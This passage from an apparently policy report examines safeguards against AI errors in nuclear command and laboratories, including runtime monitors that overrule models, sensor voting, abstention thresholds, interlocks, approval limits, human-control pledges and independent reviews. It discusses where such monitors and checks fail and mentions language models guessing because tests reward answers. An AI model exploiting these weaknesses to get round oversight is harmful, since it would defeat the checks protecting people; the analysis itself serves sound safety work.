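These devices can still fail if a fire heats the strong link first, so designers place it close to the weak link. Owners can also be slow to install them. Sandia had the full design in production by 1977, but the Air Force kept older missiles without it on alert bombers until 1990.

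Two-person rules protect against one person making a mistake or going rogue. No one may handle a nuclear weapon or its critical controls alone, and each member of the pair must know enough to spot the other's errors. In August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota nevertheless loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them to Louisiana. Several people who should have checked the missiles skipped the check or did only part of it, and nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who needs no one else's agreement to order a launch.

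The Air Force checks software with a review called nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which a team separate from the developers searches the code for any path that could arm, launch or release a weapon without authorization. The review can catch a mistake that the developers made in both the code and their tests, but most results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it does.

It is unconfirmed whether the Air Force's current software criteria cover machine learning. Even if they do, the method would suit it poorly, because reviewers can't trace a neural network's behaviour to instructions that someone wrote. Reviewers could still treat the network as untrustworthy and analyse the ordinary code around it. If they can show that no output from the network can reach a launch or arming function, they don't need to know how the network works. That would protect the weapon, but a wrong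 output could still mislead a person who reads it.

### Keeping AI out, and keeping sensors apart

The surest way to prevent AI errors in a function is not to use AI there. The case for excluding AI is strongest for launch orders and arming, where older technology already works and speed adds little. Engineers can enforce the exclusion with separate networks, or with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

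People can easily bypass an AI exclusion by accident. A filter based on traditional statistics may fall outside the definition of AI. Staff may also paste a chatbot's paragraph into a document that goes to a computer where AI is banned. A useful exclusion therefore needs an inventory of the software that feeds the protected function, including software owned by other agencies.

Independent sensors guard against a convincing false alarm from a single source. The United States looks for confirmation from both infrared satellites and ground radars, a practice it calls dual phenomenology. Officers used direct sensor data to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and few if any safeguards in this field have stronger evidence behind them.

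The benefit of using several sensors depends on how many must agree that an attack is under way. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms per million harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | About 2,000 |
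| Both of two sensors | About 2% | 1 |
| Any two of three sensors | About 0.03% | 3 |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than relying on one sensor, which is why reactor protection systems often use similar voting. The advantage shrinks if all three sensors send their data through the same AI model before the vote. An enemy may also destroy a radar early in an attack, so planners must decide in advance whether the loss of a sensor's signal counts as a vote.

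### Monitors that can overrule a model

A runtime monitor is a simple program that monitors a complex one and takes over if the complex one approaches a known danger. The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers can verify a simple controller and the rule for switching to it, even though they may be unable to verify the complex one. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a complex main flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747.

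The US Air Force has put a similar system in its F-16s. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, software rolls it upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. Engineers designed it to act only at the last moment, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

A simple override can also kill people if it acts on one bad input. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a program pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

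A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A laboratory usually has one, since it can stop the robot and keep the door shut. A missile warning system does not, because suppressing a real alarm could be as disastrous as passing on a false one. A monitor there would do better to add a note to the message, such as "no satellite or radar has detected this object", than to block it. Monitors also protect only against dangers their designers could write down, so one could check whether a missile count matches the sensor data, but not whether a summary misjudges an enemy's intentions.

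### Letting a model decline to answer

Designers can also let a model pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In 1970 C. K. Chow, an American engineer, worked out when this is worthwhile. The model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If holding a tube for a day costs a laboratory $100 and releasing live virus would cost $10 million, the software should release a tube only when the estimated chance that the virus is dead is above 99.999 per cent.

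That threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is accurate to about one part in 100,000, and no laboratory has enough cases to check this. Ordinary thresholds are more realistic. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv let an image classifier decline about 40 per cent of the images, which allowed them to guarantee, with 99.9 per cent confidence, an error rate of 2 per cent on the rest.

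Their guarantee assumes that new images resemble the test images, so it fails under distribution shift, when abstention matters most. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network almost always gives highly confident answers to inputs very far from its training data. Designers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss some of them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models guess partly because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

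A classifier that declines to judge unfamiliar events also creates more work for people during a crisis. Suppose it assesses 4,000 events a year and passes one in 1,000 to an officer, which is four a year. If a crisis doubled the traffic and made half of it unfamiliar, the officer would get about 11 a day. Commanders would need extra staff ready for that, and would have to practise with the classifier declining often.

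### Labels, updates and planted errors

An analyst's label on the Chinese ship report of 2026 might have prompted someone to check its central claim before aircraft took off. American intelligence agencies already require analysts to cite their sources. A label saying only that AI helped with a report would add little, because nearly every report may soon carry one. Readers need to know which claims came from a model, which model it was, and which documents it used, so that they can open the documents.

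Such labels also help when two reports appear to confirm each other but both rest on the same chatbot answer. They help only if someone acts on them. In 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi informant was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report on mobile biological laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the report in his speech to the UN the next year. An agency that discovers a false AI claim would have to find every report that repeated it, which is impossible if people have copied the text without the label.

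Controlling updates guards against a new version failing at something the old one did correctly. Operators freeze the version they tested, check that the installed copy is identical, test each new version on the cases that caused past failures, and install it in a few places first. The security company CrowdStrike skipped the last step in July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

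A frozen version, however, keeps its known faults and security holes, and a commercial supplier may stop supporting it. The US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical AI is a possible compromise. It lets manufacturers get advance approval for specified kinds of change, along with the tests each change must pass. Military models would need a similar arrangement before the Pentagon could meet its goal of deploying new ones within 30 days and still test them carefully.

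The most direct measure for people who use the software is training in which instructors plant errors. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 volunteers who ran a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but some still accepted wrong advice. The study was also very small.

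In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that explaining automation bias to people on a simulated flight task made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction. The explanation did not help them notice problems that the automation failed to report. Instructors should therefore run exercises that include omissions as well as false alarms, for example by deleting a real missile track from a summary. The benefit probably fades, so crews would need these exercises regularly, and again whenever a new model makes different mistakes.

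### Interlocks, lists and approvals in laboratories

A physical interlock prevents a dangerous action until some condition is met, whatever command the software sends. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, relied on software for safety and left out hardware interlocks that an earlier model had. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the earlier model contained a similar software error but that its interlocks had kept patients safe.

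In a high-containment laboratory, a steriliser door could stay locked until a sensor inside the load has measured the required temperature for the required time. The sensor should be wired directly to the lock, so that an AI agent with a wrong record cannot open the door. This would stop untreated waste from leaving through that door, but a worker could still take it out through another one. A badly placed sensor could also reach the required temperature while the middle of the load stayed cool, and staff bypass interlocks that often get in their way.

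A permitted-action list limits what an agent can do with the equipment, such as which organisms it may handle and at what volumes and temperatures. The program that checked GPT-5's designs at Ginkgo applied such a list. It stopped many unusable plates but let two flawed ones through. Lists are better at catching forbidden steps than harmful combinations of allowed ones. With 20 allowed actions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, too many for anyone to review. A laboratory could instead approve complete procedures and let the agent change only a few quantities within set limits.

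Human approval can catch a plan that satisfies every rule but makes no sense. It fails when people have too much to approve. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, often with good reason, because so many were irrelevant. Approving 100,000 robotic experiments a year at one minute each would take one person more than four and a half hours every day. It makes more sense to save approval for irreversible steps, such as taking a sample out of containment, and to give the approver a fresh measurement instead of the agent's own record.

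Separate screening of DNA orders protects against a design tool that proposes something hazardous without the user knowing. It works best when a different organisation runs it with different software, because a tool that missed a danger in its own design may miss it again as the screener. Updated screening did well in the Microsoft-led test, but only on variants of known threats. A laboratory that makes DNA on its own benchtop machine may bypass the supplier and so avoid screening, unless the machine does it.

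### What states have promised about human control

Most nuclear policy on AI has concentrated on one safeguard, the person who decides on a launch. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, made it US policy that AI should not compromise certain nuclear safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* quotes the main one. The section sets no test that a system must pass.

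The United States and China made their joint statement on 16 November 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23) cites that statement and a similar Franco-British policy, and calls for further commitments. The table gives the main wording of each commitment.

| Commitment | What people must control or do |
|---|---|
| US law, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
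| US–China statement, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Franco-British policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" |

The differences matter for malfunctions because a president who ordered a launch after reading a false AI-written assessment would have fully met the American and US–China wording. The Franco-British policy also requires human control of the actions that inform the decision. The UN text covers whole systems, and the Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they keep control.

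The resolution isn't binding, and every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports that 118 states voted for it, 44 abstained and nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American objection, made about a companion resolution on military AI in general, to "centralized control over a critical technology".

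Diplomacy in 2026 produced little that was binding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) mentions. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control", and the American one announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to help rivals avoid misreading each other. An incident channel could help prevent such a misreading if an AI fault set off an alert that the other side noticed.

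On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They mentioned AI in early warning, which the UN resolution's main demand does not mention. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

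### Errors that happen before the decision

Critics generally support these commitments but think they protect the wrong stage of the decision process. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams shares Shanahan's and Lin's concern about AI that shapes what leaders know before they decide. She asks what human control means if leaders have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

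The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. A pledge about the launch decision does not cover this use of AI.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons also does not cover a conventional attack on nuclear forces. The New Republic discusses "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable a missile before an enemy can fire it. If an AI system wrongly predicted a launch, a commander might order a conventional strike on the missile without breaking any promise about human control of nuclear weapons. The other side could still respond with nuclear weapons.

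Agahi cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example from conventional warfare of the harm bad intelligence can cause. The strike is relevant to AI only if a model helped select the school, but it illustrates how human decisions are limited by the quality of the information behind them.

The commitments still have some value. They rule out the fully automatic launch system that a leader might build to make threats more believable, and they give officers grounds to object if someone proposes one. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Su et al., 2025) finds that states have no shared definitions of "human control" or "human in the loop", so two governments could sign the same commitment and build very different systems.

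Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. He wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, report regularly on their use of AI, and accept independent audits. A firebreak is a runtime monitor, and it is just as hard to decide what it should block. If it could stop a genuine order, commanders would see it as a threat to the "always" half of the always/never rule. Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would make any false alarm less dangerous, whether or not AI caused it.

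### When an extra safeguard adds risk

Governments usually respond to a near miss by adding another check. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this can make an accident more likely. He was writing about guards at nuclear sites but drew on accidents in many industries.

A part added for safety can cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had installed as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, an additional guard may use knowledge of the site to steal from it. An AI system that checks other systems' warnings could raise a false alarm or pass on a bad update.

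People may also check less carefully because they expect a colleague to find the problem. If a lone reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, two reviewers who each relax and miss 40 per cent will together miss 16 per cent, even if their mistakes are independent. The pair does better than the lone reviewer only if each misses less than about 32 per cent. Skitka and colleagues found some support for this worry in a flight simulation, where two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation failed to report.

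Sagan's last concern is that organisations may take more risks because they feel protected. A laboratory might run more dangerous experiments after it buys an AI safety monitor, so the danger could stay the same or increase.

Redundancy often works. Airliners fly safely with spare engines and hydraulic systems, and the Berkeley researchers found backup staff and equipment in all the reliable organisations they studied. Sagan accepts this, but objects to adding safeguards without asking how people will respond to them. Shirking also isn't inevitable. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

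The design of a backup may matter more than the number of backups. A direct sensor feed that officers can consult adds evidence and cannot start an alert. A second AI model that can raise the alarm by itself adds a source of false alarms, and it may add little evidence if it was trained on data similar to the first model's. Organisations can test a backup's effect by planting errors before and after they add it and comparing how many get through.

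### Who checks

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, most recently rewritten in January 2023. It requires that such weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, new tests after significant changes and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. But the directive applies to weapons, not to warning displays or chatbots that summarise intelligence, so the errors most likely to mislead a president fall largely outside it. Because it is departmental policy, the Barrier Removal Board created in January 2026 may be able to waive parts of it.

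Fewer people are now available to carry out independent tests. Congress set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save over $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but the smaller office can examine fewer of them.

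The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a process specifically for nuclear uses of AI. Several agencies, including Strategic Command and the NNSA, would write a common framework for assessing risk. Evaluators would measure hallucinations on realistic, probably secret, data. They would also watch operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply the framework. The AI office and the research agency DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates decisions about warheads and the forces that deliver them.

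The memo's strongest part is its proposal to test people and software together, because neither the directive nor the nuclear reliability tests clearly cover that combination. The memo sets no maximum acceptable number of errors. It also gives the main role to agencies that want to use AI, so an outside reviewer would still be needed. A policy fellow wrote the memo, which comes from outside the government and does not bind any agency.

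A nuclear fail-safe review is one way to get an outside view. Williams describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick led a US review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Because the reviews are secret, reviewers can look at real weaknesses, but the public cannot tell whether anyone fixed them.

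Williams argued in September 2026 that every nuclear-armed state urgently needs a new kind of review that accounts for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that adequate testing is possible. She doubts that any of these assumptions still holds. She also observes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expert. A periodic review is weaker when the software changes faster than the reviewers return, but it could partly make up for this by checking how the organisation approves updates, as well as the versions in use that year.

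The Firebreaks project is looking for more specific measures. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes it as a joint effort with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation. The partners plan to draw up a list of policy options, test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. They consider the 2024 law a necessary step but think it can't prevent every kind of accident AI might cause.

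The Arms Control Association held an event on the subject in September 2026, announced in its *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), with Shanahan and Lin among the speakers. In November its magazine published *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), which calls for agreements between states that turn human control from a political principle into working safeguards. The association did not present all of this work as part of Firebreaks. The European Leadership Network still says the Firebreaks partners will deliver their menu of measures, so there are no exercise results yet to show whether officers using these measures would catch a false report in time.
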